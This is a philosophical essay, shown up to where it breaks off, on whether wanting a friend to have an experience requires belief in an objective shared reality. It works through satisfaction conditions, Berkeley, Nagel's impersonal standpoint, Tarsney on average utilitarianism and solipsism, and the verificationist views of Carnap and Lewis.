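# Can wanting a friend to have an experience be understood without an objective shared reality?

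## What is being asked when someone wants a friend to have an experience

A father wants his daughter to enjoy her first term at university. A woman hopes that her sister, far away and out of touch, is well. Philosophers call a preference *other-regarding* when its object is how things are for someone else and the person who holds it wants that for its own sake. Moral philosophers and psychologists have long disputed whether anyone really has such preferences. Metaphysicians and philosophers of mind ask a different question, which is what such a preference is about. The common-sense answer is that it is about the other person, who lives in the same world as oneself. But some philosophers deny that there is an objective world common to everyone, and others see no use for the idea. It is not obvious that these philosophers can state what they want for their friends.

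Suppose Ana wants her friend Ben to hear a concert on Friday evening. She has sent him her ticket because she will be travelling. She wants him to hear the music even though she will not hear it herself and may never learn whether he went, since they seldom write to each other.

An egoist will doubt this description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, defenders of altruism insist that people sometimes act from an ultimate desire for another person's well-being, while egoists maintain that every ultimate desire is self-interested. The encyclopedia's entry on altruism gives a case much like Ana's, in which one person gives another a book simply to benefit him, thinking that he will enjoy it. If Ana in fact sent the ticket to earn Ben's gratitude, then she has a different preference, and the puzzle applies instead to anyone who does want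 something for a friend for its own sake, even if such people are rare.

### Cause, picture, evidence and satisfaction

Ana may have her preference because Ben played her a recording of the piece years ago, or because she feels guilty about a forgotten birthday. Knowing the cause would explain why she has the preference, but not what she prefers. We also can't identify what someone wants by finding what would end the desire. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, recalls Wittgenstein's objection to Bertrand Russell, who seems to have assumed that we can. If a man wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, it would follow that he had wanted the punch. A bad enough quarrel with Ben might end Ana's wish in the same way. *some implications of radical empathy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about grief. The object of grief is the person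 lost, so a drug that removes the grief does not give the mourner what she wants.

Ana also has a picture of Ben's evening. She forms it by *empathic modelling*, which means representing another person's state by imagining or simulating it with one's own mind. She runs through the slow movement in her head and supposes it will be something like that for him. This picture cannot be what she wants, because she already has it on Wednesday.

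Ana might learn about Ben's experience from a letter he writes, or from an acquaintance in the next seat who describes his face. Many empiricist philosophers have held that such evidence works by analogy with one's own case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* gives the example of frustration: when I fail to solve a problem, I am aware of the problem, my frustration and my resulting behaviour, but with another person I observe only the problem and the behaviour, and infer the frustration. Likewise, the acquaintance hears the music start, sees Ben wipe his eyes, and infers what he feels. The argument from analogy has serious critics, but on any account of the evidence Ana could end up with a false belief, for example if Ben stays at home and writes a polite lie, or if he goes but his letter gets lost.

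The preference's *satisfaction condition* is what has to be the case for it to be fulfilled. *Desire's Own Reasons* defines a desire for x as satisfied if and only if x obtains. Shaw presents the same idea as the standard view, on which a desire is a relation between a person and a proposition (something that can be true or false), and the desire is satisfied if the proposition is true. On this view, Ana gets what she wants if Ben hears the concert on Friday, whether or not she finds out and whatever she feels.

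That may sound odd, because "satisfied" has a second sense. When a hungry man eats, he is satisfied because his hunger ends in its normal way. Shaw argues that this is a separate concept, and that a pill that merely erased his hunger would not satisfy him in this sense. Ana may never be satisfied in this way, since her wish may simply fade over the following weeks. But a desire can come true without this kind of satisfaction. In one of Shaw's examples, Alice wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" played at her funeral, and her executor has some reason to arrange it even though Alice no longer has any mental states.

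The standard view has opponents, and Shaw claims not to favor it either. One objection, which Shaw takes from the philosophers McDaniel and Bradley, concerns a man who loses his desire to eat but eats anyway to avoid offending his host. It seems wrong to say that the meal satisfied his earlier desire, even though he did eat. Shaw replies that the objection switches between the two senses of "satisfied". The example also may not apply to Ana. Derek Parfit, who introduced the idea of desires conditional on their own persistence, gave the wish that someone's life go well as an example of a desire without that condition. If Ana's wish is of this kind, then even if she forgot about the concert on Thursday, whether Ben went on Friday would still matter for the wish she had.

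*Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) defends the standard view against this objection and against underspecification, the objection that the view cannot capture the specific ways in which a desire is to be satisfied. Suppose Ben hears every note through a wall, from the car park. It is more or less true that he heard the concert, but Ana would probably protest that she meant something else. So although her picture of the evening is not itself what she wants, it may help determine what is.

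Whether Ana herself is better off is a separate question. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* argues that a person benefits from a satisfied desire only if she is aware that it is satisfied, and only while she has the desire and what she desires is the case. Even this demanding condition presupposes that a desire can be satisfied without the person knowing, since otherwise requiring awareness would add nothing.

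Decision theorists represent a person's preferences with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example varies only whether Ben hears the concert and whether Ana ends up believing that he did.

| Outcome | Ana cares only that Ben hears it | Ana cares only that she believes it |
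|---|---|---|
| Ben hears the concert, and Ana believes that he did | 1 | 1 |
| Ben hears the concert, and Ana believes that he did not | 1 | 0 |
| Ben misses the concert, and Ana believes that he heard it | 0 | 1 |
| Ben misses the concert, and Ana believes that he missed it | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ only where Ana is mistaken. If she expects her beliefs to turn out accurate, she will post the ticket under either function, and nobody could tell from the posting which of them is hers. (Most people presumably have some mixture, and want both the friend's pleasure and the good news of it.)

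Before assigning any numbers, we also have to decide what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are ways the world might be, there are four of them. If they are instead possible courses of Ana's own experience, and she never comes across any sign of her mistake in the two middle rows, then the first and third rows could be the same outcome, and so could the second and fourth. A function cannot assign two numbers to one outcome, so anyone who counts outcomes this way must either express the preference in the left-hand column another way or conclude that nobody has it.

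### Three claims about a shared reality

People with very different ideas of reality can accept the standard view and agree that Ana gets what she wants if and only if it is true that Ben hears the concert, but disagree about what that truth requires. Much of the disagreement is about whether it requires an "objective shared reality", a phrase that can mean at least three things. The *external-world claim* is that there is a physical world that does not depend on any mind. The *other-minds claim* is that whether another person has an experience does not depend on what I believe or experience. For example, whether Ben hears the music does not depend on what Ana believes or experiences. The *single-facts claim* is that one set of facts holds for every point of view. Most people accept all three without distinguishing them, but someone could reject one and keep others.

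The eighteenth-century Irish philosopher George Berkeley gave up the external-world claim. In *Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous*, his spokesman Philonous argues that sensible things are ideas and that an idea cannot exist unless some mind perceives it, so the notion of matter existing apart from all perception is inconsistent. This makes Berkeley an idealist, someone for whom reality consists of minds and what is in them. Philonous explains that when he denies that things exist outside the mind, he means all minds, not his own in particular. The cherry tree in the garden still exists when the gardener goes indoors, because God perceives it.

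Berkeley kept the other-minds claim. Philonous grants that we have neither immediate evidence nor demonstrative knowledge of other finite minds, but he thinks they are probable because we see "signs and effects indicating distinct finite agents like ourselves", while we see no sign of matter. The strength of this reasoning is doubtful. The summary under *berkeley epistemology of mind* in PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes other minds as under-discussed in his work and especially troublesome given his principle that we cannot perceive minds as we perceive objects. But this difficulty concerns Ana's evidence about Ben's mind, and nothing in Berkeley's system makes Ben's hearing depend on her.

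Berkeley also kept the single-facts claim, though he had to defend it against an objection. Hylas, the other speaker, objects that an idea in my mind cannot be in yours, so on Berkeley's principles no two people ever see the same thing. Philonous answers that much of this dispute is about the word "same". If builders gut a house and put new rooms inside the old shell, one man may call it the same house and another may not, though they agree about every wall and room. Philonous adds that anyone who insists on a common original to which different people's perceptions all refer can find one in the mind of God. For Berkeley, then, Ben and the woman in the next seat can hear one concert, and we can describe what Ana wants in nearly the same words as before. An idealist who did without God would need some other support for the single-facts claim.

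*Solipsism* is the view that only one's own mind exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the solipsist from the sole survivor of a nuclear war who correctly believes that his is the only mind left. The survivor understands what it would be for someone else to be alive and in pain. The solipsist attaches no meaning to that supposition, because by "pain" he understands "my pain". The survivor can accept the other-minds claim, and if he hopes that somebody in a distant bunker is comfortable, his hope has content even though nothing fulfils it. The solipsist rejects the claim, so if Ana were a solipsist, "Ben hears the concert" could only be about her own experience, such as reading an enthusiastic letter. The Encyclopedia observes that no great philosopher has espoused solipsism, and philosophers mostly treat it as a limit that their own views should not reach.

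Someone can reject a physical world independent of all minds and still believe in other people's minds, as Berkeley did. Barta (2020), in the draft paper *Epistemic Barriers and Practical Dualism*, describes us as once removed from the external world and twice removed from other minds, which lie behind it. Barta then takes it as true by definition that if scepticism about the external world is right, I may be the only person with any welfare. This follows if "external world" covers everything outside one's own mind, including other people, but not if it means only a physical world independent of all minds.

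The external-world claim does not guarantee that a friend exists, either, as one of Barta's own thought experiments shows. Barta imagines a utilitarian, who believes that one ought to maximise everybody's total welfare, and who cannot rule out being a Boltzmann brain. Such a brain forms by a chance fluctuation of matter, with apparent memories of a life that never took place. If Ana were one, the matter around her would be real, but Ben would not exist.

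Someone can also reject only the single-facts claim. They might accept that the concert hall exists and that Ben's hearing does not depend on Ana, but still hold that the music is present from Ben's point of view and absent from Ana's, and that there is no wider standpoint from which both belong to one list of facts. The natural reply is that one list can hold both, as "present to Ben" and "absent to Ana", but whether that leaves anything out is disputed. A solipsist can keep the single-facts claim, because if there is only one point of view, the facts cannot vary between points of view.

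*Instrumentalism* here means the view that to call something real is only to say that a model containing it predicts one's experiences well. It is easy to confuse with solipsism, but an instrumentalist can say that Ben is real, because a model with Ben in it predicts letters, jokes and returned books far better than a model without him. When someone asserts or denies the solipsist's claim that there is only one mind, the instrumentalist asks what difference it would make to anything one will experience. That reply is harder to give about Ben's Friday evening, which by hypothesis may make no difference to anything Ana will experience.

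### Five answers and where they part

Philosophers and others who have thought about the matter give broadly five answers to the question of what Ana's preference is about.

- For the realist, she wants a certain state of a world that contains her and Ben alike, and she can think of that world from an *impersonal standpoint*, on which she is merely one person among others who are equally real.
- A preference concerns only one's own experiences and predictions, on another view, and Ben comes into Ana's as part of the model with which she predicts.
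- Others trace the preference to imagining being Ben, which may yield an *empathic preference* (a ranking of being one person in one situation against being another person in another situation) or a *sympathetic preference* (that Ben fare well, held by an Ana who remains herself).
- It is also possible that recognising Ben as another person comes before any idea of an objective world, in which case her preference does not have to wait for that idea.
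- Finally, Ana and Ben may each have a point of view with no single set of facts covering both, so that what she wants is for something to be so from his.

These answers differ on two questions. The first is whether people care what happens to others even if they will never find out, which is the difference between the first and third rows of the table. A realist can easily describe such care. Anyone who describes preferences only in terms of the holder's experience must either explain it some other way or argue that people are wrong about what they want.

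The other question is about Ana's mental picture of Ben's evening. She makes it from her own memories of music, and Ben may hear the slow movement quite differently. Anyone who thinks her preference depends on this picture has to explain what would make it a correct picture of his experience, and what makes it a picture of Ben when it might fit a stranger in the same row just as well.

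## The realist view: the preference is about a world both people share

A realist takes Ana's wish literally. She and Ben live in one world, in which Ben either will or will not hear the concert on Friday evening, and she wants him to hear it. The argument for this reading starts from the wish's satisfaction condition.

1. Ana's preference comes true if and only if Ben hears the concert.
2. Her believing that he heard it does not make it come true, and neither does her relief at the news.
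3. To grasp what she wants, then, Ana has to grasp the difference between Ben's hearing the concert and anything that she herself believes or feels about it.
4. Anyone who grasps that difference already thinks of Ben's experience as something that does not depend on her own beliefs and experiences. That is the other-minds claim.

This argument concerns the content of a preference and does not prove that Ben exists. The lone survivor's hope for somebody in a distant bunker has the same kind of content, although nothing fulfils it. If the argument is sound, it rules out having such a hope while rejecting the other-minds claim. A critic can accept the wording of the first premise but resist the second, for instance by holding that "Ben heard it" only means that a model that includes his evening predicts Ana's experiences well.

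Grief makes that second premise easier to accept, since a drug that ended a widower's grief would not bring back his wife. He may also want the pain to stop, which the drug would achieve, but that is a separate preference with a different object. Fear often works the same way. A hiker who sees a bear nearby wants the bear to be somewhere else, and taking a tranquilliser would calm the hiker without moving the bear. If Ana spent Friday worrying that the ticket had gone astray, a pill for the worry would not help fulfil her wish.

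The example shows that the widower wants something other than the end of his grief, but this is not enough to establish the realist view. Someone could still say that he wants more of his own experiences of his wife's company. Cases in which a person never learns the outcome are more directly relevant to that suggestion.

### Nagel's argument from the impersonal standpoint

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made a more ambitious argument about reasons for action in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He thought Ben's interests could give Ana a reason to do something for him even if she had no desire for his good, though a common answer is that her reason comes from such a desire. Adrian Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the structure of the self*, describes Nagel's aim as showing that a rational person can act directly on altruistic considerations. By altruism Nagel meant ordinary considerateness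 as well as heroic sacrifice.

Nagel began with prudence, people's concern for their own futures. Ana can act for Ben's benefit only if Ben already has interests, so, as Piper explains, Nagel expected altruistic reasons to take their form from self-interested ones. If Ana will need a visa in March, the view Nagel opposed, which philosophers associate with David Hume, holds that only a present desire, such as wanting her trip to go well, can move her to apply now. Nagel replied that the future need is itself a reason. Ana can split the thought "I will need a visa in March" into a tenseless judgement that she needs a visa at a certain date and a statement of how that date relates to the present. Someone who saw reasons only in present needs would be treating the present as more than one time among others.

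The argument about altruism replaces times with persons. In Piper's example, her statement "I need a laptop" implies both the impersonal judgement that Piper needs a laptop and what Nagel called the basic personal premise, that she is Piper. Taking the impersonal standpoint means describing the world, including oneself, without that premise.

Nagel also needed a distinction between two kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out his 1970 definition, in which every reason has a general form: for any person *p* and any event *A*, if *A* has a certain feature, then *p* has some reason to promote *A*. The reason is subjective if the description of the feature refers back to *p*, and objective if it does not. The encyclopedia's example is phoning a friend, and Ana's ticket works equally well. Her reason for sending it might come from either of these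 principles:

- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The principle about making someone happy is objective. If it is the source of Ana's reason, then Ben's being her friend is incidental, and she had just as much reason to send the ticket to a stranger who would have enjoyed the music as much. The principle about *p*'s friend is subjective. (Nagel later adopted Derek Parfit's terms for the two kinds, "agent-neutral" for objective reasons and "agent-relative" for subjective ones.)

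The charge of solipsism comes from an example Piper quotes. T. N. has gout, and somebody is about to step on his toes. He judges that he has a reason to move his foot, and for Nagel that judgement includes accepting a justification for moving it, or for wanting it moved. He can also judge impersonally that T. N. has a reason to move his foot. The question is whether this judgement still includes accepting a justification for anything before he adds "and I am T. N."

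If the reason is subjective, T. N.'s interests justify T. N. in acting but give nobody else a reason to want anything. From the impersonal standpoint, T. N. is merely somebody, so he accepts a justification when he thinks of himself as "I" but cannot accept it when he thinks of himself as someone. Nagel called this practical solipsism, which Piper explains as the view that one is more real than others. A person with only subjective reasons can know that other people feel pain, but Nagel objected that he cannot carry this knowledge into his practical thinking. Nagel concluded that all genuine reasons are objective. In Christine Korsgaard's summary, if something is good for me to have, then we must regard it as good absolutely that I should have it.

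### Objections, a retreat and a revival

Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Nagel in a 1974 paper, *Altruism, Solipsism, and the Objectivity of Reasons*. William Thomas describes the reply in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (2026), published in *Dianoia*, an undergraduate philosophy journal at Boston College. Sturgeon reconstructed Nagel's reasoning as follows. Someone who accepts subjective reasons has impersonal judgements that do not move him as the matching "I" judgements do. This supposedly commits him to denying that everything he can say about himself in the first person can be said equally well in the third. That denial is supposedly solipsism, because it makes the self irreducibly special.

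Sturgeon attacked the steps of this argument, and his most damaging objection was that Nagel relied on two unstated assumptions. One is that a judgement moves a person only if he recognises it as a judgement about his own reasons, or can infer such a judgement from it and his other beliefs. The other is that anyone who judges from the impersonal standpoint must ignore which person he is. Together they imply that no impersonal judgement can move anybody, so Nagel himself must deny the thesis whose denial he equated with solipsism. Without these assumptions, the charge of solipsism fails. A baseball player may believe that the runner on first base has reason to steal second, and regard this as a merely subjective reason. The belief can still move him, because he knows that he is the runner.

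Piper doubts the inference to solipsism for a different reason. She imagines believing fervently that someone ought to clean up the garbage in the neighbourhood, but not being moved to do it until she adds that she is that someone. This may be because she does not think of herself as merely "someone". Piper adds that she may also have strong empathy for other people and a strong sense that they are real. These feelings fall short of the altruism Nagel wanted, which was supposed to hold universally and necessarily, but they are enough to defeat solipsism because a person who has them does not regard others as less real than herself.

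This objection fits Ana well. She may care about Ben because they have been friends for twenty years, and she may never have thought of herself as one person among billions, but that would not make her a solipsist. Her affection alone does not show that she isn't one, since people also grow attached to characters in novels without thinking that those characters experience anything. She is not a solipsist because she senses that Ben's experience of the music would be as real as her own, which is already most of the other-minds claim.

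Piper grants Nagel that accepting an impersonal standpoint on oneself undermines at least the solipsist's assumptions about what she can know. But Piper thinks his argument risks proving too much. If judging that there is an objective reason always includes accepting a justification for acting on it, it is hard to see how anyone could justify refraining, and altruism would become compulsory in every case. Piper also doubts that recognising that others are real reliably leads to helping them. In her example, my own concerns drop away when I see a wasp settle on your hamburger as you are about to bite. But a vivid sense of other people's troubles can also make a person feel invaded and retreat into privacy.

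According to Thomas, Nagel gave up the argument because of Sturgeon's objections. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) still defends some agent-neutral reasons. He imagines a burn victim in hospital who asks how the pain of the groaning man in the next bed could give him any reason to want that man to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question crazy and answers that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the burn victim's own. But he no longer claims that logic forces this answer on anyone. He thinks someone who holds that pain is bad only for its owner is being unreasonable but is not contradicting himself.

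Nagel also denies in these lectures that all reasons are agent-neutral. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise, but other people have very little reason to care whether he does. He groups such ambitions with the particular concerns for other people that reflect one's relations with them. On this account, Ana's special concern for Ben gives her a reason that a stranger need not share. The stranger still has some reason to be glad if Ben enjoys himself, because pleasure is good from any standpoint. This suits friendship better than the 1970 doctrine did, and it remains realist, since Nagel holds that people can understand both kinds of reason from outside the viewpoint of the person who has them.

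Thomas concedes that Sturgeon refuted the original argument but thinks that its conclusion can be saved. He asks the reader to imagine an impersonal being who knows every fact, including what each person's experience is like, and who controls what everybody does. Such a being would have no reason to make person A favour A's interests over B's. Now suppose that it "jumps" into A's mind. Thomas argues that it learns nothing by doing so, even though it seems to learn that it is A and that A's happiness will be its own. It already knew that A has the sense of being A and that B has an equally real sense of being B. The thought that A's happiness is "mine" therefore adds no information and gives the being no reason to favour A. It would have such a reason only if solipsism were true, because the facts would then include that nobody else has experiences.

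One objection is that finding out who one is changes what it makes sense to do. If Ana hears an airport announcement for a missing passenger, she starts running only when she realises that she is the passenger. Thomas replies that such knowledge tells people which actions are open to them, since each controls only one body, which is different from giving them a reason to prefer one outcome to another.

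A more serious difficulty is that the impersonal being has no interests of its own, so its lack of a reason to favour A does not show that A lacks one. An egoist can say that the complete list of facts includes the fact that each person has a special reason to look after himself. The impersonal being would know this fact, but it would give the being no reason to favour anyone. Thomas needs an independent argument that there are no such facts, and the jump does not provide one. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, calls ethical egoism "wickedly hard to refute", and Thomas's argument does not make it much easier to refute. His conclusion would also be a problem for friendship. If "it is mine" can never supply a reason, it is hard to see how "he is my friend" could, and Ana would again have no more reason to give the ticket to Ben than to an equally musical stranger.

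### How much realism the preference needs

Since Nagel's 1970 argument probably fails, the realist is left with the argument from satisfaction conditions, which requires much less. It depends on the other-minds claim but not on the external-world claim. In Berkeley's world, no matter exists independently of all minds, but Ben can still hear the concert without Ana's knowing, or miss it while she believes he heard it, so every step of the argument still holds.

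Whether Ana's wish requires a shared reality depends on exactly what she wants. If she wants Ben to have a certain musical experience, it is enough that his mind exists and has that experience. If she wants him to hear these particular musicians play on Friday, something must connect him to the musicians. Most people would say that the hall and the vibrating air do this, and Berkeley would say that God does. Either answer is enough, but a philosopher who believed in many minds with nothing to connect them could make sense only of the wish about Ben's experience.

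The external-world claim is also not enough for Ana on its own. Nagel describes how physics reaches an objective picture of the world by leaving out how things look, feel and sound to any particular observer. A complete description of Friday evening in those terms would include the pressure waves that reach Ben's ears and the changes in his nervous system, but it would contain no points of view, so it would leave out what the slow movement is like for him. Some philosophers respond by analysing experience in behavioural or functional terms. Nagel thinks they discard the problem, and he credits solipsism with more insight because the solipsist at least recognises what needs explaining.

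He proposes that people have a general idea of a subject of experience and count themselves as one instance of it. He borrows a warning from Wittgenstein. If Ana imagined the feeling of hearing music as located in Ben's body, she would only have the idea of *her* hearing something over there. She needs the idea of Ben hearing it, which she gets by thinking of her own point of view as one among others, much as a person can think of space as having no privileged centre. On this account, although she represents Ben's evening by imagining it, she is still representing an event in his life.

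Ana's preference depends on a *conception* of other people, which is weaker than a belief that they exist. Piper quotes a passage from Nagel's 1970 book in which he says that avoiding solipsism requires the conception of other persons like oneself, but "not necessarily the belief that there are any". Ana could therefore have her preference while seriously doubting that Ben exists, though it comes true only if he exists and hears the concert.

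The impersonal standpoint is more demanding. In the same passage, Nagel requires that a person be able to describe every feature of her situation impersonally without losing anything, which comes close to the single-facts claim. Thomas assumes that claim when he gives his impersonal being one complete list of facts. Ana's wish does not obviously depend on the claim. Her wish requires that Ben's hearing not depend on her, and someone could accept that while doubting that one list could include everything true from his point of view and everything true from hers.

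### If Ana is unsure that anyone else exists

In his 1979 lectures, Nagel says that one can only refute arguments that realism is impossible, and grow more confident in realism as those arguments fail. That leaves room for a small doubt about whether there is a world beyond one's own experience. Christian Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, shows that on some moral theories even a small doubt makes an enormous difference to what Ana should do.

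Total utilitarianism measures how good a world is by adding up the welfare of everyone in it. Average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of welfare subjects, meaning beings whose lives can go well or badly. Suppose Ana gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion, and believes that if it is false there are 100 billion welfare subjects, which is roughly the number of human beings who have ever lived. She can provide one unit of welfare, either to herself or to Ben, and she wants to maximise the expected value of the world. (We can set the average before she acts at zero without affecting the comparison.)

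| Who gets the unit | Gain in average if others exist | Gain in average if only Ana exists | Expected gain in average | Expected gain in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | about 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Ben | 10⁻¹¹ | 0 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.999999999 |

The total view implies that Ana should count her own welfare one part in a billion more than Ben's, a difference that could never matter in practice. The average view implies that she should count it about 101 times as much, so if she could cancel her trip and use the ticket herself, she should do so unless Ben would enjoy the concert more than 101 times as much as she would. This happens because the average view divides total welfare by population. One unit of welfare hardly changes the average in a world of 100 billion, but if Ana is alone, her welfare is the average. The ratio is approximately 1 + *cN*, where *c* is the probability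 of solipsism and *N* is the population if solipsism is false, so doubt begins to matter once *c* is no longer tiny compared with 1/*N*.

Tarsney uses a much larger population, because animals are presumably welfare subjects too. He counts more than 10¹⁸ mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. His average utilitarian, Ava, also puts solipsism at one in a billion, and must choose between one unit for herself and a thousand units each for a thousand others. The selfish option has a thousand times the expected value. If Ava had believed in only 100 billion subjects, the generous option would have had about ten thousand times the expected value of the selfish one, so how selfishly she should act under the theory depends heavily on the size of the population.

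Tarsney defends one in a billion as a lower limit on the probability of solipsism. He thinks it overconfident to be more than 90 per cent sure that common sense is right about the basic nature of the world or, if it is wrong, that the truth is something nobody has thought of. That leaves at least one per cent for all the known alternatives, and solipsism is not millions of times less plausible than the others. He also ran what he calls an extremely unscientific survey on social media, in which the median answer among those who gave a precise figure was one per cent. At that probability, even with 100 billion subjects, Ana's own welfare would count about a billion times as much as Ben's.

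This problem is more serious for average utilitarianism than for Ana. Tarsney points out that it can arise without solipsism. An average utilitarian who gives a 1 per cent chance to a universe of 10²⁰ subjects, and 99 per cent to one of at least 10⁵⁰, must base her decisions almost entirely on the smaller universe. He sees three possible responses, which are to reject such theories, add a special rule for decisions under risk, or accept egoism. Teruji Thomas proposes a rule that divides expected total welfare by expected population. This removes the problem about solipsism, but it sometimes recommends an option that gives a lower average in every possible outcome.

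Another reply, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Saving average utilitarianism from Tarsney*, lowers the probability by appealing to self-indication, the principle that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If Ana's estimate of one in a billion did not yet account for this evidence, the principle divides it by about 100 billion, and the ratio falls from 101 to almost exactly one. But the same principle would make her nearly certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains as many observers as any theory she takes seriously allows.

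Ana can send the ticket without settling any of this, because she wants Ben to hear the concert, and that wish does not involve an average. Her utility function assigns 1 to his hearing it and 0 to his not hearing it. If he does not exist, the outcome is 0 whatever she does, so for this wish, that possibility gives her no reason to choose one action over another. Her doubt lowers the expected value of sending the ticket by one part in a billion. Solipsism could change her decision only if she also wanted something for herself, such as to keep the money the ticket costs, and the two wishes were already almost exactly equal in strength.

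## The view that a preference concerns only one's own experiences and predictions

The realist's argument requires Ana to distinguish Ben's hearing the concert from everything she will ever experience. Some philosophers have doubted that she can, because they think the words "Ben hears the concert" get their meaning from the experiences that would lead Ana to accept or reject them, such as reading his letter or seeing him in his seat. If so, her preference must be about her own experiences, or about how well she predicts them.

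This view is a claim about meaning, whereas egoism is a claim about motives. It would apply equally to someone who gave away everything he owned, since he too could only want what he was able to mean.

### Carnap's construction of other minds

Rudolf Carnap (1928), in *The Logical Structure of the World; and, Pseudoproblems in Philosophy*, tried to show in detail how a person could build up every concept, including that of another mind, from what is immediately given in experience. Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, the philosophers known as logical positivists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes his aim as designing linguistic frameworks that would supply all the objects and concepts science requires. He began with a person's "elementary experiences" and one relation between them, remembered similarity. From these he defined colours and other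 sensory qualities, and then physical things, including the person's own body. If Ana followed his instructions, she would reach Ben's mind like this:

1. Among physical things, she picks out those that resemble her own body in size, shape and movement. One of them is Ben's, and so far it is only a body.
2. She notes which of her feelings regularly accompany visible events in her own body. For example, her eyes fill when music moves her. Carnap calls this the expression relation.
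3. When she observes the same events in Ben's body, she assigns the matching feelings to it.
4. She fills the gaps using regularities from her own mental life, about which experiences occur together and which follow which.
5. She works out what his words stand for, giving more weight to things that are near him or that have just affected his senses. His reports then allow her to assign him more.

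The feelings Ana assigns in the third step are her own, because the construction has not yet produced any others. Carnap accepts that Ben's whole sequence of experiences is therefore "nothing but a rearrangement of my own experiences and their constituents". Ben may have an experience unlike any Ana has had, but each of its ingredients must have occurred in her experience. Carnap also infers that no other mind can exist without a body through which it expresses itself.

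Carnap rejected both solipsism and its denial, although the view that a preference concerns only one's own experiences and predictions sounds like solipsism. He holds in *The Meaning Criterion* that a statement has factual content only if one can at least conceive of experiences that would support it or its opposite. He imagines two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who go to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. They will agree on whether it is there and on its position, shape and height. They disagree only when the realist adds that the mountain is real in itself and the idealist denies it. Neither can propose an experiment to settle this, so Carnap concludes that neither is asserting anything in this dispute.

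He treats other minds in the same way. One can translate "A is now joyful" into a statement about A's expressions, acts and words, or into a conditional statement about how A would react in certain circumstances. The realist wants to add that A has consciousness. In response, Carnap distinguishes what a statement says from what a person happens to picture while making it. Someone who says that a bench is small may picture it as green, but the statement does not mention the colour. Carnap thinks that philosophers who assert the reality of other minds are trying to put such a picture into words.

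On this view, the slow movement Ana plays in her head would only accompany her thought that Ben hears the concert, and would not be part of the thought's content. Carnap allows that such pictures often have great practical importance. But that does not help much here, because Ana cares about Ben's felt experience. She would not think her wish had come true if Ben's body sat in the hall and wept while he experienced nothing.

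The English philosopher A. J. Ayer held a similar view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that I must define other people in terms of the behaviour of their bodies, and ultimately in terms of my own sensations. An odd result is that "I am in pain" is a claim about a feeling, while "Ben is in pain" is a claim about behaviour. Ayer later rejected the account.

Carnap also weakened his position, though less. In a 1961 preface he still maintained that concepts of physical things are reducible to concepts of one's own experience, but he gave up the claim that every statement about things can be translated into a statement about sense data. By then he was inclined to think that concepts of other people's mental states resemble the theoretical concepts of physics, whose meaning observation only partly fixes. This matters for preferences because, if no statement about Ana's experiences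 is equivalent to "Ben hears the concert", then no preference about her experiences is equivalent to wanting him to hear it.

### Lewis on toothache

In *Experience and Meaning*, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis (1934) accepted that a meaningful claim must have some connection with possible experience, but denied that the experience must belong to the person making the claim.

Lewis observes that Berkeley's argument against matter also works against other people, if it works at all. By that argument, Ana could not know that Ben is more than one of her ideas. Lewis asks how one could suppose that one has an interest in "that untouchable you outside my mind". But the same reasoning would also remove the past and the future, leaving only the present moment, which Lewis regards as absurd.

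To avoid this result, he distinguishes the moment when someone has a thought from the moment when something would verify it. When he thinks of the wall behind his back, he has memories, images and expectations in mind, but the perception that would verify his thought is the one he would have if he turned round. If the thought were only about his present images, he could never be wrong about the wall. So even an ordinary belief about one's surroundings refers to something beyond the experience of having it.

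Lewis also distinguishes two meanings of "verifiable". It can mean that we can say what sort of experience would confirm a claim, or that we have a way to reach that experience. In 1934 nobody had seen the far side of the moon or knew how to get there. But people could say what they would expect to find if they landed, and according to Lewis this was enough to give their belief a meaning. The practical obstacles affected only whether they could be sure of it. He adds that it does not matter for meaning whether the verifying experience would be mine, yours or nobody's.

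Lewis then compares two toothaches, one that he fears he will have tomorrow and one that you have now. He cannot verify tomorrow's pain today, and he can never verify yours. But he can imagine either pain without having it, so he can say what would make a claim about it true. A robot could have a swollen jaw and behave exactly like someone with toothache without feeling any pain. Lewis argues that whether you are like the robot is a question of fact, and that a positivist who defines your pain as your behaviour has assumed the answer.

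The two cases are not quite parallel, because Lewis will be there tomorrow to feel his own toothache. He concedes that he could never verify your pain, since any pain he felt would be his. A follower of Carnap could object that when Lewis tries to imagine your pain, he only imagines a pain of his own and attaches your name to it. To answer, Lewis would need to explain how anyone can think of an experience as someone else's, which Nagel hoped to do with his general idea of a subject of experience.

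Still, Lewis's comparison defeats the simple argument that Ana cannot mean what she cannot check. If that argument were sound, then on Wednesday she could not mean anything by her hope that she will enjoy her own Saturday, either. Carnap's criterion is also less of an obstacle than it first appears, because it requires conceivable experiences that would support a statement without specifying whose they must be. Ben's hearing the slow movement is one such experience, and an empiricist who counts it can state Ana's preference in ordinary words. Carnap cannot do this because he also requires that everything be constructed out of one person's experiences.

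### Wanting a model to prove accurate

A more recent version of the view, held by instrumentalists, starts from prediction. Its defenders have had to explain what it implies for preferences, and much of what follows comes from their online debates with realists. Instrumentalists take their experiences, or "inputs", as given, and call things real only as parts of models that predict those inputs well. They may call their most accurate model "the real world", but they will transfer the name if they find a better one. They refuse to add that something called reality causes the inputs, because they think this claim wouldn't improve their predictions.

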